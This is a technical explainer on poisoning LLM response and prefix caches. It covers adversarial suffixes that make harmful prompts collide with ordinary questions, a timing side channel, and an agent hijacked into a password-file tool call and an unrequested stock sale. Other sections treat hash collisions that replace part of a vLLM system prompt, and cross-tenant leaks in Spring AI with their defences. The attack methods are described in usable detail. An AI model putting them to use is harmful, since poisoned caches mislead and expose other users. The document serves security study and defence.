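A program finds the suffix by repeatedly changing its tokens and keeping the changes that bring the text closer to the target. It also penalises wording that a language model scores as improbable, so that filters for garbled text are less likely to catch the result. With a vocabulary of 30,000 tokens, there are about 10<sup>89</sup> possible 20-token suffixes.

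The attacker can't see which embedding model the application uses, so they search for a suffix using a surrogate, a public embedding model on their own computer. Models trained for similar tasks tend to place the same texts close together, so a suffix that works on the surrogate often works on the hidden model too.

The attacker also cannot look inside the cache, but can recognise a hit by its fast reply. CacheAttack first times some requests that are sure to hit and some that are sure to miss. It then checks which group a new response time is closer to.

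The attack has two versions. CacheAttack-1 tries each candidate on the application. It has to wait for the previous entry to expire before each new trial, because the old entry could otherwise produce the hit. Its many requests are also easy to notice. CacheAttack-2 tries candidates on the surrogate and contacts the application only to confirm a promising one. The team considers it more practical.

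### Hit rates on GPTCache, AWS and Azure

For the main test, the researchers drew 50 ordinary questions at random from Natural Questions, a public collection of search questions. They used GPT-5.2 to help assemble 4,185 harmful prompts on subjects such as exposed passwords, unauthorised payments and dangerous health advice. In each trial they submitted a harmful prompt with its suffix, then sent the ordinary question and checked whether it matched the planted entry.

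GPTCache used the embedding model e5-small-v2 with a threshold of 0.8, and the surrogate was BGE-small. The baseline was a genetic algorithm, which varies and recombines suffixes and keeps the ones that score best. The table gives the percentage of ordinary questions that matched a planted entry.

| Method | GPTCache | Semantic KV cache | AWS | Azure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No attack | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
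| Genetic algorithm | 36.2 | 34.0 | 12.4 | 15.2 |
| CacheAttack-1 | 86.9 | 85.8 | 80.6 | 88.3 |
| CacheAttack-2 | 83.1 | 80.4 | 78.2 | 86.7 |

On GPTCache, 81.1% of the questions received a reply with the injected behaviour under CacheAttack-1 and 77.1% under CacheAttack-2. These rates are slightly lower than the hit rates because the model sometimes refused the harmful prompt, so the planted entry held a refusal. Changing the answering model made little difference to CacheAttack-2's hit rate, which stayed between 81.0% and 84.6% across five models, as expected when the cache does its matching before any model runs.

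Fifty questions is a small sample. If each counts as one independent trial, a rate of 86.9% has a margin of error of about nine percentage points either way. Chance could easily explain the gap between the two versions of CacheAttack, but not the gap between either version and the baseline. The rates aren't multiples of 2%, so they must average several attempts per question, but the paper doesn't give the number. The test also favoured the attacker, because the later user sent the exact question the suffix was built for.

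The threshold of 0.8 may also have helped, because it is low for this model. Its similarity scores normally fall between about 0.7 and 1.0, according to its Hugging Face documentation page, *e5 small v2*. Zhang, Liu and colleagues call 0.8 conservative because GPTCache's default in their account is 0.7. Unrelated prompts still did not match automatically, as the genetic algorithm's 36.2% shows.

Two later tests suggest that the attack doesn't depend on a loose threshold. Zhang, Yao and colleagues rebuilt the attack with e5 and a threshold of 0.90, and 91.6% of 798 poisoned entries succeeded. Their attacker had the embedding model but did not know the later user's exact wording. *LaCache* also gave the attacker the embedding model. About 95% of its attack queries produced the intended reply, and of those, 80% matched the target with BGE embeddings and 79% with MiniLM. Overall success was therefore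 about 75%.

A stricter threshold nevertheless stops this attack much better than it stops attacks that copy the question. When Zhang, Yao and colleagues raised the threshold enough to reject 5% of genuine hits, they also rejected 95.5% of the CacheAttack entries, and the success rate fell from 91.6% to 4.1%. The same step rejected only 37.2% of the entries from the three original constructions. This is probably because an unrelated prompt starts far from the target, and the suffix brings it only just close enough. In *LaCache*'s version, for instance, the search stopped as soon as the similarity reached 0.85.

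The 4.1% figure could be too optimistic, since the researchers tested the stricter threshold on entries they had already made. An attacker who expected that threshold could keep searching for a closer match. The result still weakens the claim that the trade-off is unavoidable, because the stricter threshold removed nearly all of the collisions in the test but only a twentieth of the genuine hits.

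### Transfer between embedding models

Zhang, Liu and colleagues tested whether an operator could protect the cache by keeping the embedding model secret. They built suffixes on each of four public models and tried them on all four. The table gives the hit rates as percentages.

| Cache's model | MiniLM surrogate | GTE surrogate | E5 surrogate | BGE surrogate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MiniLM | 93.4 | 80.1 | 55.9 | 50.7 |
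| GTE | 78.6 | 92.1 | 60.4 | 56.1 |
| E5 | 54.2 | 58.3 | 94.0 | 86.9 |
| BGE | 49.8 | 52.6 | 81.7 | 93.1 |

When the surrogate was the cache's own model, hit rates were 92.1–94.0%. With a different surrogate, they ranged from 49.8% to 86.9%. MiniLM and GTE transferred well to each other, as did E5 and BGE, but transfer between the two pairs was much weaker. The researchers attribute this pattern to similarities in architecture and training.

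The main test on GPTCache used suffixes built on BGE to attack E5. Of the twelve combinations in which the surrogate and target models differ, this one is the most favourable to the attacker. With a less suitable surrogate, an attacker might have succeeded on little more than half the questions.

*LaCache* found weaker transfer in a related test. It used 200 attack queries built on BGE-large, each containing the target question and asking for a normal answer followed by a harmful sentence. All 200 matched in a cache that used BGE-large. The match rate was 65.0% with Qwen3's embedding model, 59.5% with GTE, 38.5% with E5 and 23.0% with MiniLM.

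The two studies' results differ most for transfer from BGE to E5, at 86.9% in one and 38.5% in the other. The thresholds probably explain part of the gap. *LaCache* used a threshold of 0.888 for E5. Zhang, Liu and colleagues mention only 0.8, which is strict for MiniLM and loose for E5. But suffixes built on MiniLM matched in the E5 cache only 54.2% of the time, so a loose threshold cannot be the whole explanation. The studies also used different sizes of BGE and different kinds of attack query.

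Secrecy makes the attacker succeed less often, but the threat remains even at the lowest success rate measured. An attacker who fails with one surrogate can try another, and can tell from the response times which attempts worked. Adding a secret text to every key, a defence covered later, also makes the surrogate less accurate.

### Hijacked tool calls and a trading agent

A false match can do more damage in a software agent, which acts by calling tools such as a database search or a payment function. Zhang, Liu and colleagues tested agents whose cache stored tool calls with their results. On a hit, the agent used the stored result without running the model's reasoning or calling the tool.

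The ordinary tasks came from the Berkeley Function Calling Leaderboard, a benchmark that lists the correct tool for each request. The researchers paired each task with a malicious request to display a computer's password file, built a colliding query, and then sent the ordinary task.

| Measure | No attack | Semantic cache under attack | Semantic KV cache under attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tasks that matched the planted entry | – | 90.6% | 87.1% |
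| Correct tool selected | 93.2% | 8.7% | 13.1% |
| Correct final answer | 87.0% | 3.2% | 7.9% |

The paper defines the tool measure inconsistently. Its formula for the attacked agent counts how often the agent chose the attacker's tool, so 8.7% would mean that the attack mostly failed. The numbers make sense only if the measure is the rate of correct choices. In the semantic cache, 9.4% of tasks did not hit the planted entry. An agent that picks the right tool for 93.2% of those tasks would get about 8.8% of all tasks right, very close to the reported 8.7%.

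The researchers tested every task against the same malicious request, after checking that the answering model, Qwen3-8B, would comply with it. The results therefore measure how reliably a collision misdirects an agent once a harmful entry is in the cache, not how often an attacker could get such an entry past a model that refuses more requests.

The team also built a simulated financial agent with GPTCache, the larger model Qwen3-32B and a tool for placing stock orders. Without an attack, a user asked for investment advice based on recent news, and the agent replied cautiously and made no trade. In the attack, the attacker first sent a query that made the agent generate a response containing an order to sell 5,000 shares of "Stock A". GPTCache stored the response as usual. A second user then asked an ordinary question about market news, which matched the planted entry, and the agent placed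 the sell order on that user's account.

This was one staged demonstration, so it gives no success rate. The harm depended on the agent's design as well as on the collision, because the agent treated a stored order as permission to trade even though the second user had never asked to sell anything. A later section covers safer ways to handle cached tool calls.

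## Collisions in prefix and image caches

A prefix cache saves the model's intermediate computations for the opening of a prompt and reuses them only when the keys match exactly, so a near match doesn't help an attacker. But early versions of vLLM, a widely used open-source program for running LLMs, built those keys with a hash function designed for speed. Wu, Ying and colleagues showed that an attacker could use an ordinary computer to give two different prompts the same key.

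### How vLLM builds its keys

vLLM splits a prompt into blocks of tokens, normally 16 to a block, and computes a key for each full block:

*k*<sub>*i*</sub> = hash(*k*<sub>*i*−1</sub>, tokens in block *i*, extras)

Here *k*<sub>*i*−1</sub> is the key of the previous block. The extras are anything else that affects the computation, such as an identifier for an image in the prompt.

vLLM's *Automatic Prefix Caching*, a page of its documentation, gives an example with three blocks: "A gentle breeze stirred", "the leaves as children" and "laughed in the distance". The third key depends on the second, which depends on the first, so the third key stands for the whole sentence. The same last four words after a different opening would get a different key. The keys have to work this way because the values that a model computes for a token depend on all the tokens before it.

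When a new prompt arrives, vLLM hashes its blocks in order and reuses stored values until it reaches a hash that isn't in the cache. Suppose blocks hold four tokens, and a 14-token prompt shares its first ten tokens with an earlier one. vLLM reuses the values for the first two blocks, or eight tokens. The third block matches only in part, so the model computes the values for the remaining six tokens.

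If two different blocks share a key, vLLM can load values computed from an attacker's text in place of the user's, so the model never processes the user's tokens for that block. The rest of the prompt is still the user's, including the last token, which the model uses to look back over everything before it. Wu, Ying and colleagues point out that the reply therefore differs both from the normal one and from the one the attacker's full prompt would have produced.

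The damage can also spread to later blocks, because the model computes them from the poisoned values and vLLM then stores the results under their usual keys.

### Why a fast hash collides

vLLM used Python's built-in hash function, which programs normally use to find items quickly in a table. An accidental collision there costs only a little time, because the program goes on to compare the items themselves. For whole numbers, including token numbers, the function is simple arithmetic that anyone can run backwards.

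A toy hash for cache keys starts with *h* = 0 and, for each token number *t*, replaces *h* with the last two digits of 7*h* + *t*. The tokens (12, 5) give 12 and then 7 × 12 + 5 = 89. An attacker who wants to begin with token 3 has 7 × 3 = 21, so the second token must be 89 − 21 = 68. The tokens (3, 68) then have the same key as (12, 5).

The real function has 2<sup>64</sup> possible values, or about 1.8 × 10<sup>19</sup>, while a model's vocabulary has about 150,000 tokens. Subtraction therefore almost never gives the number of a real token, so the attacker needs several filler tokens. Three tokens give about 3 × 10<sup>15</sup> combinations, far fewer than the number of possible values. Four give about 5 × 10<sup>20</sup>, which is enough to expect a match.

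Trying those combinations one at a time would take far too long. But the function is reversible, so an attacker can search forwards from the start and backwards from the target for a value that both searches reach. The paper's search covers about two billion values in one direction and at most 17 billion in the other.

To defend against this kind of precomputation, Python has mixed a random number into its hashes of text since version 3.2.3, but it doesn't do so for whole numbers. The first block has no predecessor, so vLLM used Python's empty value, `None`, in place of a previous key. Up to Python 3.11, this made the keys harder to predict, because the hash of `None` depended on a memory address that usually changed each time the program started. Python 3.12 made that hash a constant, which made deliberate collisions more feasible, according to NVD's *CVE-2025-25183*, an entry in the US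 government's database of software flaws.

### Replacing part of a system prompt

Wu, Ying and colleagues tested the attack on their own server, running vLLM 0.6.4 with Python 3.12 and a small open model, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct. They used the structure of xAI's published system prompt for its chatbot Grok, and targeted the 16-token block containing the date. Their replacement block had 12 tokens of instructions and four filler tokens. The instructions redirected the model from a popular Python package to one controlled by the attacker.

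Finding the filler took about 30 minutes on two CPU cores in a machine with 128 GB of memory. That costs about $0.05 at Amazon's prices. Because the keys were equal, the genuine prompt then matched the poisoned block every time, and the model's output changed. The paper doesn't report how often the model recommended the attacker's package.

The poisoned block has to enter the cache before the genuine one. If the genuine block is already there, the attacker's prompt matches it, and vLLM reuses the genuine values without processing the attacker's text. A busy application's system prompt is usually in the cache, because vLLM deletes the least recently used blocks first.

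The team found that Grok and the chat services of OpenAI, Kimi and Qwen put the date in their system prompts, so part of the prompt changes every day. An attacker could store a poisoned version of the next day's block shortly before the change. If the block stayed in the cache until then, it could for the next 24 hours affect everyone who shared the cache. The attacker would also have to know the system prompt exactly, because a single wrong token changes the key of its block and of every block after it.

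This doesn't show that those services were vulnerable. The hash functions that OpenAI and Google use are not public. The paper lists xAI as a user of SGLang, another program for running LLMs. SGLang's prefix cache doesn't use a hash that an attacker could make collide in this way. The same team also used collisions to make automated reviewers overlook harmful code and images.

### What a secret seed adds

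The simplest fix is to mix a secret random number, called a seed or salt, into the hash when the server starts. An attacker then cannot compute collisions in advance and has to send messages in the hope of producing one.

Wu, Ying and colleagues estimated the cost for a cache with 50,000 stored prompts of 400 tokens each. Each prompt has 25 blocks, which makes 1,250,000 stored keys. A new message of the same length also has 25 blocks, so the expected number of messages before one of them collides is

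2<sup>64</sup> / (25 × 1,250,000) ≈ 5.9 × 10<sup>11</sup>

The paper rounds this up to 2<sup>40</sup>, or about 1.1 × 10<sup>12</sup>, and puts the cost at $88 million. Without the rounding, the cost would be about $47 million. That would pay only for a collision with whichever stored block happened to match. Hitting one particular block would take 1.25 million times as many messages.

A seed adds no computing time, but servers that share a cache must use the same seed and keep it secret. The estimate applies only to attackers who guess without knowing the seed. An attacker who learned it could go back to the half-hour search.

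### Why SHA-256 needs about 2<sup>128</sup> attempts

SHA-256 is a secure hash function, meaning nobody knows a faster way to reverse it or find a collision than trying inputs. Its 256-bit output allows 2<sup>256</sup> possible keys. An attacker who wants any two texts with the same key needs far fewer attempts than that, because each new text could match any earlier one.

Suppose the attacker hashes *n* texts and there are *N* possible keys. The texts form *n*(*n* − 1)/2 pairs, or about *n*²/2, and each pair matches with probability 1/*N*. The expected number of matches is therefore about

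*n*² / (2*N*)

Among *n* random hashes with *N* possible values, the expected number of matching pairs is about *n*²/2*N*. This reaches one half when *n* = √*N*, and the chance of at least one match is then about 39%. For SHA-256, √*N* is 2<sup>128</sup>, or about 3.4 × 10<sup>38</sup>. A computer that made a trillion hashes a second would need about 10<sup>19</sup> years to make that many.

The same formula shows how weak a short key is. LMCache, an add-on that works with vLLM, reduced image identifiers to 16 bits, which allows only 65,536 values. The square root of that number is 256, and in VulDB's *LMCache 729ff73 Cache poisoning*, the person who reported the flaw describes tests in which the first collision appeared after about 260 identifiers on average and took less than a millisecond to find.

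Replacing a particular system prompt is harder than finding any two inputs with the same key, because the target key is fixed. Wu, Ying and colleagues estimate that it would take about 2<sup>255</sup> attempts for SHA-256.

SHA-256 adds only a few milliseconds to a model call, which usually takes hundreds. In *Avoiding hash collisions in prefix cache*, a user on vLLM's forum hashed 50,000 tokens on an Apple M2 chip in 0.83 milliseconds with the built-in hash and 3.64 milliseconds with SHA-256. An earlier edition of vLLM's *Automatic Prefix Caching* gives a delay of 100 to 200 nanoseconds per token, or about 6 milliseconds for 50,000 tokens.

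### Images with the same bytes

A secure hash can't prevent collisions if the program leaves out part of the input before hashing it. In the formula *k* = *H*(*S*(*d*, *m*), *id*), the previous fault was in the hash *H*, while the image fault was in serialisation, *S*, which turns the input and its metadata into a sequence to hash.

vLLM represents an image in a prompt as a run of identical placeholder tokens, which it later replaces with values computed from the picture. Two prompts with the same wording and different pictures can therefore have exactly the same tokens. To tell them apart, vLLM adds a hash of the image to the key of each block that contains placeholders.

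Versions 0.7.0 up to 0.9.0 hashed only the raw pixel data. According to Debian's *CVE-2025-46722*, an image of 30 by 100 pixels and one of 100 by 30 could then get the same hash. For example, the pixel sequence 1, 2, 3, 4, 5, 6 can fill two rows of three or three rows of two, which gives two different pictures with the same bytes.

A cache key can also omit colour information. Some image formats store a number for each pixel and a separate palette that gives the colour for each number. If 1 means white in one palette and black in another, identical pixel data can produce two different pictures.

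The fix in vLLM 0.9.0 converts every image to one standard colour format and includes its dimensions in the hash. Wu, Ying and colleagues found that the hash also left out the shape of video and other numerical arrays, and the fix adds that too. Audio was much less exposed, because vLLM loads it as a single row of numbers. NVIDIA's TensorRT-LLM later adopted the new method in full.

For images, SGLang used SHA-256 but kept only 30 bits of the result so that it would fit in the prompt as a stand-in token. An attacker would need only about 2<sup>15</sup>, or 32,768, images to find a matching pair, and about a billion attempts to match a chosen image. SGLang later kept 64 bits, which raises the number of images needed to find any matching pair to about 2<sup>32</sup>, or 4.3 billion. That is still feasible, and the team produced a working 64-bit collision. For images already in a graphics processor's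 memory, SGLang used a simplified version of xxHash, a fast hash that an attacker can reverse directly.

### Current defaults and remaining exposure

vLLM strengthened its prefix cache in stages. Its developers fixed the predictable hash in version 0.7.2, according to OpenCVE's *CVE-2025-25183*, which lists no workaround for earlier versions. They offered SHA-256 as an option from 0.8.3 and made it the default in 0.11. Operators can still choose a 128-bit xxHash for speed, although vLLM's documentation warns that it could increase the risk of collisions and leak private information between customers.

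The table combines the February 2026 survey by Wu, Ying and colleagues with later public records. AIBrix, LMDeploy, rtp-llm, TGI and FastDeploy are other programs for running LLMs.

| Software | Cache | Weakness in the key | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| vLLM | Prefix | Predictable built-in hash | Fix in 0.7.2; SHA-256 by default since 0.11 |
| vLLM | Image | No dimensions or colour format | Fix in 0.9.0 |
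| AIBrix | Prefix | Fast hash (xxHash) | Fix adds a random seed |
| LMDeploy | Prefix | Predictable built-in hash | Developers confirmed the flaw; no fix in the survey |
| rtp-llm | Prefix | Fast hash (Jenkins) | Developers confirmed the flaw; no fix in the survey |
| TGI | Prefix | Fast hash (xxHash) | No fix in the survey |
| SGLang | Image | 64-bit key; no shape or data type | Fix awaiting acceptance in late October 2026 |
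| LMCache | Image | 16-bit key | Fix in 0.5.5 |
| FastDeploy | Image | No shape or data type | Patch available |

LMDeploy, rtp-llm and TGI may have changed their hashes since the survey, but the evidence for SGLang is more recent. OSV's *CVE-2026-10775* (2026), an entry in a database of open-source flaws, covers versions up to 0.5.11 and lists the fix as awaiting acceptance. In VulDB's *sgl-project/ sglang 0.5.11 Cache Poisoning*, the reporter warns that upgrading may not be enough, because entries stored under the old keys could stay in use. Operators should therefore clear the image cache or change the key format when they install a fix.

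The flaw in FastDeploy is the same mistake that vLLM fixed in 2025. VulDB's *PaddlePaddle FastDeploy 2.4.1_20260331_0 hash collision* traces it to hashing an array's raw bytes without its shape and data type. NVD's *CVE-2026-10800* lists a patch.

The official severity scores are mostly low. OSV's *CVE-2025-25183* (2025) rates vLLM's prefix flaw at 2.6 out of 10, partly because it classes the attack as highly complex. OSV's *GHSA-c65p-x677-fgj6* (2025) rates the image flaw at 4.2. For LMCache, OSV's *CVE-2026-10813* (2026) gives 1.1 and describes a difficult attack that requires local access. The reporter proposed 7.4 on an older version of the scale and argued that anyone who can send images over the network could attempt the attack. A search that takes less than a millisecond does not seem difficult, although the surrounding prompts also have to match.

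A newer vLLM entry, GCVE's *CVE-2026-7141* (2026), also concerns cache blocks, but it describes uninitialised memory rather than a collision, and its validity is disputed.

Some newer designs also use fast hashes. NVIDIA's Dynamo, which distributes requests among servers running vLLM or SGLang, identifies videos with a 64-bit fast hash called XXH3. According to NVIDIA's *Multimodal KV Routing*, the hash covers the frames, their shape and data type, and details such as the frame rate. Including this information avoids the serialisation fault, but a 64-bit key is too short to rule out deliberate collisions, even if the hash function were secure.

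## Cache keys that omit the user, and writes to the store

vLLM's image fault came from hashing a picture's pixels without its dimensions. Response caches can have the same kind of fault, with worse results. If something affects the answer but is missing from the key, the application can give one person's answer to someone who needs a different one.

Suppose two companies, Alder and Birch, use the same HR assistant, and an employee at each asks, "How many days of annual leave do I get?" Alder gives 25 days and Birch gives 30. The model would answer both correctly, because the application adds the right company's handbook to the prompt. But if the cache compares only the questions, whoever asks second gets the other company's answer. The questions are identical, so their similarity is 1 and no similarity threshold can tell them apart.

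This mistake needs no attacker. An attacker at Alder could do more harm by storing a false answer for Birch's employees to receive.

### What else belongs in the key

The company is only one of the things that can change an answer.

| Missing from the key | Question | Why the right answer differs |
|---|---|---|
| User | "What is my balance?" | Each customer has a different balance |
| Permissions | "What did the board decide in March?" | A director may read the minutes, but a new employee may not |
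| System prompt | "What is a safe dose of ibuprofen?" | One assistant advises adults and another advises parents of small children |
| Model version | "Who holds the marathon record?" | A newer model knows about a more recent race |
| Retrieved documents | "How long do I have to return this?" | The shop has changed its policy from 30 days to 14 |
| Conversation history | "Tell me more" | One conversation is about Valkey and another is about Python |

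The "Tell me more" example comes from AWS's *Multi-turn conversation caching*, which recommends embedding the recent conversation instead of only the last message. Its sample code cuts each of the last six messages to 200 characters and joins them. This distinguishes a conversation about Valkey from one about Python, but two conversations that differ only after the 200th character of a long message still produce the same text.

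Adding details to the embedded text is also unreliable because the embedding may barely change. A post on tianpan.co (2026) gives the example of two users, Jane and Bob, who each write that they can't log in and give their email address. Both messages are close enough to the same stored question to match it, so Bob receives the reply meant for Jane, including her password reset link.

Two messages with the same complaint but different addresses can be similar enough to produce a cache hit. As a simplification, suppose a message's embedding is the sum of the vectors for its parts. If the complaint contributes (4, 0), Jane's address (0, 1) and Bob's address (0, −1), the messages are at (4, 1) and (4, −1). Their cosine similarity is 15/17, or about 0.88, which is a hit at a threshold of 0.8.

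A safer design keeps identity and context in separate fields that must match exactly, and uses similarity only to compare the questions. In a sample cache from Redis, which makes a database that many applications use for caching, each entry has a tenant (the customer organisation it belongs to), a language setting and a model version, and the search considers only entries whose values match those of the request. Oracle's list of fields to match also includes the security scope, the version of the prompt template and the policy on sources.

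Developers can test these fields. A demonstration program from Oracle sends eight requests. The first creates a cache entry, and the next two reuse it, one with the same wording and one with a paraphrase. The other five check that the cache doesn't reuse an answer when the question is not quite similar enough, the tenant, model or source has changed, or the entry has expired.

Retrieved documents are the hardest input to handle this way. Two wordings of one question often retrieve slightly different passages, so requiring identical passages would reject many good matches. The application would also have to search its documents before it could check the cache. A single version number for the whole document collection avoids both problems, but then editing any document invalidates every stored answer.

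### The fault in Spring AI

Spring AI, an open-source framework for building LLM applications in Java, includes a semantic cache that stores answers in Redis. On 2 December 2026, Spring disclosed CVE-2026-59417, a flaw in this cache that allowed both accidental leaks and poisoning between users.

`SemanticCacheAdvisor`, the component that runs the cache, separated entries only by a hash of the system prompt, as Torres explains in *Cross-User Information Disclosure and Cache Poisoning in Spring AI Redis Semantic Cache* (2026). Applications often give every user the same system prompt, so all users of such an application shared one pool of answers. The cache could return a reply containing one person's data to anyone who asked a similar question, and an attacker could plant a reply for later users. Entries saved through the advisor never expired.

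The flaw affects applications in which several users share one advisor. An application that put the user's name in its system prompt would have kept users' cache entries separate by accident, because each name produces a different hash.

The affected versions run from 1.0.0 until the fix in 1.0.11, from 1.1.0 until the fix in 1.1.10, and from 2.0.0 until the fix in 2.0.3. A separate patch release, 2.0.2.1, also contains the fix. Spring (2026) released 2.0.3 on 20 November, so users of the 2.0 line had 12 days to upgrade before the disclosure.

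VMware, which scores Spring's flaws, rated this one 9.1 out of 10, according to OffSeq's *CVE-2026-59417* (2026). The rating assumes an attacker needs no account. For an application that requires users to sign in, changing that one assumption lowers the score to 8.1.

As of 2 December, OffSeq had found no reports of exploitation, no public attack code in two major collections and no attack traffic on its own sensors. That is weak reassurance, because the disclosure was only hours old and the attack needs no special code. An attacker types a question into the application, so the request looks like any other.

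### An earlier fix and a new boundary

Spring had already repaired the same cache once. Spring's *Semantic Cache Cross-Tenant Isolation Bypass via SHA-256 Truncation* (2026), published on 20 August, describes how a shortened hash of the system prompt could let applications with different system prompts share answers. The flaw affected only version 2.0.0, and Lutra Security's *CVE-2026-59308* (2026) gives it a score of 4.2. The repair separated applications with different system prompts more reliably, but users with the same system prompt still shared cached answers.

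In the formula *k* = *H*(*S*(*d*, *m*), *id*), the August fault was in the hash *H*, while the December fault was that *id* didn't identify the user.

According to Spring's *Upgrade Notes*, the new design requires an application to supply a function that returns a scope for each request, such as a user or tenant identifier. The cache reuses answers only within the same scope. If the function returns nothing, the request bypasses the cache, so forgetting the identifier raises costs but doesn't expose data.

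Three details of the change could catch developers out:

- The scope replaces the system prompt as the boundary. Two assistants with different system prompts now share answers within a tenant unless the developer includes the system prompt in the scope.
- Developers can still choose one constant scope for everybody, which restores the shared pool. The notes explain how to do this for applications that want the old behaviour.
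- Stored answers still never expire unless the developer sets a time to live.

The upgrade also fixes a problem for developers who wrote their own version of the cache. The methods that receive the boundary value used to have defaults that ignored it, so a developer who didn't replace them got a cache shared across every boundary. Code that lacks these methods now doesn't compile until the developer writes them.

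The notes list the new scope under version 2.0.2, but the disclosure counts 2.0.2 as vulnerable. Operators running that version should upgrade anyway.

Redisson's *Spring AI Semantic Cache* documents a commercial alternative with a similar design, which separates answers by system prompt by default. Its advisor has no listed option for a user or tenant, and entries don't expire by default. Developers who call the cache directly can supply their own boundary value, which could contain the tenant. Those who use the advisor could put a tenant identifier in the system prompt to change its hash.

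### Namespaces that users can change

A namespace protects users only if the server assigns it. If the application accepts a tenant name from the user's message or browser, an attacker can send another tenant's name. Spring recommends taking the scope from a trusted source, such as the identity established when the user signed in.

Four other Spring AI flaws from 2026 show how such boundaries fail. They concern saved conversations and searchable documents rather than cached answers, but a cache can fail in the same ways.

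Spring's *CVE-2026-41712* (2026) describes the simplest case, a chat memory that used the same default conversation identifier whenever the developer didn't provide one, which could expose one user's data to another. The fix removed the default, so a program that omits the identifier now stops with an error.

The other three flaws involved the text of a database query. To search one namespace, an application usually builds a query that filters by the namespace's name. If it inserts a value from the user without escaping punctuation, the user can change or remove the filter by writing a value that the database interprets as part of the query. SQL injection, a long-standing attack on ordinary databases, exploits the same mistake.

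- Spring's *RediSearch Query via Unescaped TAG Filter Values in RedisVectorStore* (2026), from March, concerns tag filters in Spring AI's Redis document store. Tags are exact-match labels, and caches often use them to mark the user or tenant.
- Spring's *VectorStoreChatMemoryAdvisor conversation scoping can lead to cross-tenant memory exfiltration* (2026), from April, covers applications that accept a conversation identifier from the user. An attacker could put filter instructions in it and read other people's chats, including passwords and keys.
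- Spring's *RediSearch Tag Injection in RedisChatMemoryRepository Allows Cross-Conversation Data Exposure* (2026), from August, affects one search function. Three related functions in the same component neutralised their inputs, but this one didn't, so a crafted value could match every stored conversation.

Hashing the namespace before using it in a query prevents this kind of injection, because a hash written in letters and digits contains no query punctuation. The repaired Spring AI cache stores a hash of the scope with each entry. Hashing doesn't help if the attacker can choose the tenant name, because entering another tenant's name produces that tenant's hash.

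Even a correctly enforced namespace only limits how far a poisoned entry spreads. A company-wide namespace stops an attacker at Alder from reaching users at Birch, but not other users at Alder. Separating tenants does nothing on a public chatbot where everyone belongs to one tenant. Giving each user a separate namespace would stop the attacks from earlier sections in which one user stores an answer for another. It would not help if hidden instructions in a retrieved document corrupted the answer to the victim's own question and the cache then saved that answer.

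### Writing directly to the store

In the attacks described so far, the attacker asks a question and the application stores the reply. Someone who can write to the cache's database can add an entry directly. They don't need to persuade the model to say anything, and they can store a long answer without weakening the match. They can also copy the target query's exact embedding, which gives a similarity of 1.

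Attackers can get this access when a database accepts connections from the internet without a password, or when several applications share one database and one set of credentials. In the second case, a flaw in the least important application can expose the caches of all the others.

Some caches let an attacker who can write to them run code as well as plant false answers. A program often stores an object, such as a message with its settings, as bytes, then rebuilds it from those bytes in a step called deserialisation. Pickle, Python's own format for this, can include instructions to call functions during deserialisation. Loading an attacker's pickle can therefore run the attacker's commands on the application's server.

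LangGraph, a popular library for building software agents, had this weakness. It can cache the results of an agent's individual steps. According to INCIBE's *CVE-2026-27794* (2026), a record from Spain's national cybersecurity institute, the cache normally used msgpack, a safer format, but fell back on pickle for values that msgpack couldn't handle. This fallback was on by default before version 4.0.0 of the langgraph-checkpoint package.

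An attacker must first write their own bytes into the store. Positive Technologies' *Redis · Redis · CVE-2026-27794* gives three ways this could happen: a Redis server with weak or no authentication, shared cache infrastructure, and a cache file that other people can modify. The developer must also have turned caching on, because LangGraph leaves it off by default.

These conditions explain why OSV's *GHSA-mhr3-j7m5-c7c9* (2026) rates the LangGraph flaw at 6.6, well below Spring AI's 9.1. The LangGraph flaw could do far more damage because it lets an attacker run code on the server, while the Spring AI flaw gives control of only some answers. But an attacker has to break into the store before using the LangGraph flaw, and can exploit the Spring AI one just by asking a question.

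The same precautions apply to other cached files. Spring (2026) disclosed in August that Spring AI kept downloaded model files in a predictable folder. On a shared computer, another user could create that folder in advance and put a malicious model in it. If the application used the planted file as its embedding model, the attacker could influence which questions the cache treated as similar.

Operators can block most direct writes by requiring a password, closing the database to outside networks and giving each application its own credentials. Storing answers in a data-only format such as JSON also removes the pickle problem, because reading plain JSON doesn't call functions.

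### What a signature proves

Signing entries protects readers even after someone has broken into the database. When the application saves an entry, it uses a secret key *K* to compute a short code from the contents:

*s* = MAC(*K*, namespace, question, embedding, answer, expiry time)

A message authentication code (MAC) is a checksum that only someone with the secret key can produce. Before using an entry, the application recomputes the MAC and discards the entry if the result differs from the stored one. It must do this before deserialising anything, or a malicious pickle could run first.

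The signature needs to cover every field that affects how the application uses the entry. If it covered only the answer, an attacker with database access could move a genuine answer to a different question or tenant and the signature would still be valid. The attacker could also change which questions match the entry if the signature omitted the embedding, or keep an outdated answer in use if it omitted the expiry time.

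A valid signature proves that the application wrote the entry, not that the answer is true. If an attacker poisons the cache by asking a question, the application signs the false answer itself.

The table compares signatures with the other two controls.

| Attack | Server-enforced namespaces | Database access control | Signed entries |
|---|---|---|---|
| Another tenant's user asks a poisoning question | Stop it | No effect | No effect |
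| A colleague asks a poisoning question | Stop it only if each user has a namespace | No effect | No effect |
| An outsider writes to an exposed database | No effect | Stops it | Application rejects the entry |
| Someone writes with stolen database credentials | No effect | Limits which data they can reach | Application rejects the entry |
| An intruder controls the application server | No effect | Little effect | No effect, because the intruder has the key |

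Access control and signatures cost little and don't reduce the number of hits. Namespaces do, which is why operators are tempted to share answers.

### The cost of separating users

Suppose people in *g* different namespaces ask one question a total of *n* times before its entry expires. The first request in each namespace misses and the rest hit, assuming the cache recognises every rewording. The hit rate for that question is therefore

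1 − *g* / *n*

The next table applies this to a service with ten corporate customers.

| Who asks the question | One shared cache | One namespace per company | One namespace per person |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 people, once each | 99.9% | 99% | 0% |
| 20 people, once each | 95% | 50% | 0% |
| 20 people, five times each | 99% | 90% | 80% |

Separating the cache by company loses almost no hits on a question that many employees of each company ask, but it halves the hits on a rarer question. Separating it by individual leaves only the hits from people repeating their own questions, so the loss depends mainly on how often they do.

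Wu, Wang and colleagues argue that a single user rarely repeats a question. MeanCache, a 2024 design that keeps a separate semantic cache on each user's device, is based on the opposite view. Its designers studied people's ChatGPT histories and found that about 31% of queries resembled one the same person had asked before. By comparison, the hit rate in AWS's example of a busy shared assistant is 25%.

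The 31% is best read as an upper limit. Someone may ask nearly the same question twice because the first answer was poor or because they have added a detail, and in both cases they want a new reply. The two positions may also describe different services. People return to a personal assistant with the same kinds of task, whereas a customer who asks a shop about its return policy probably asks once.

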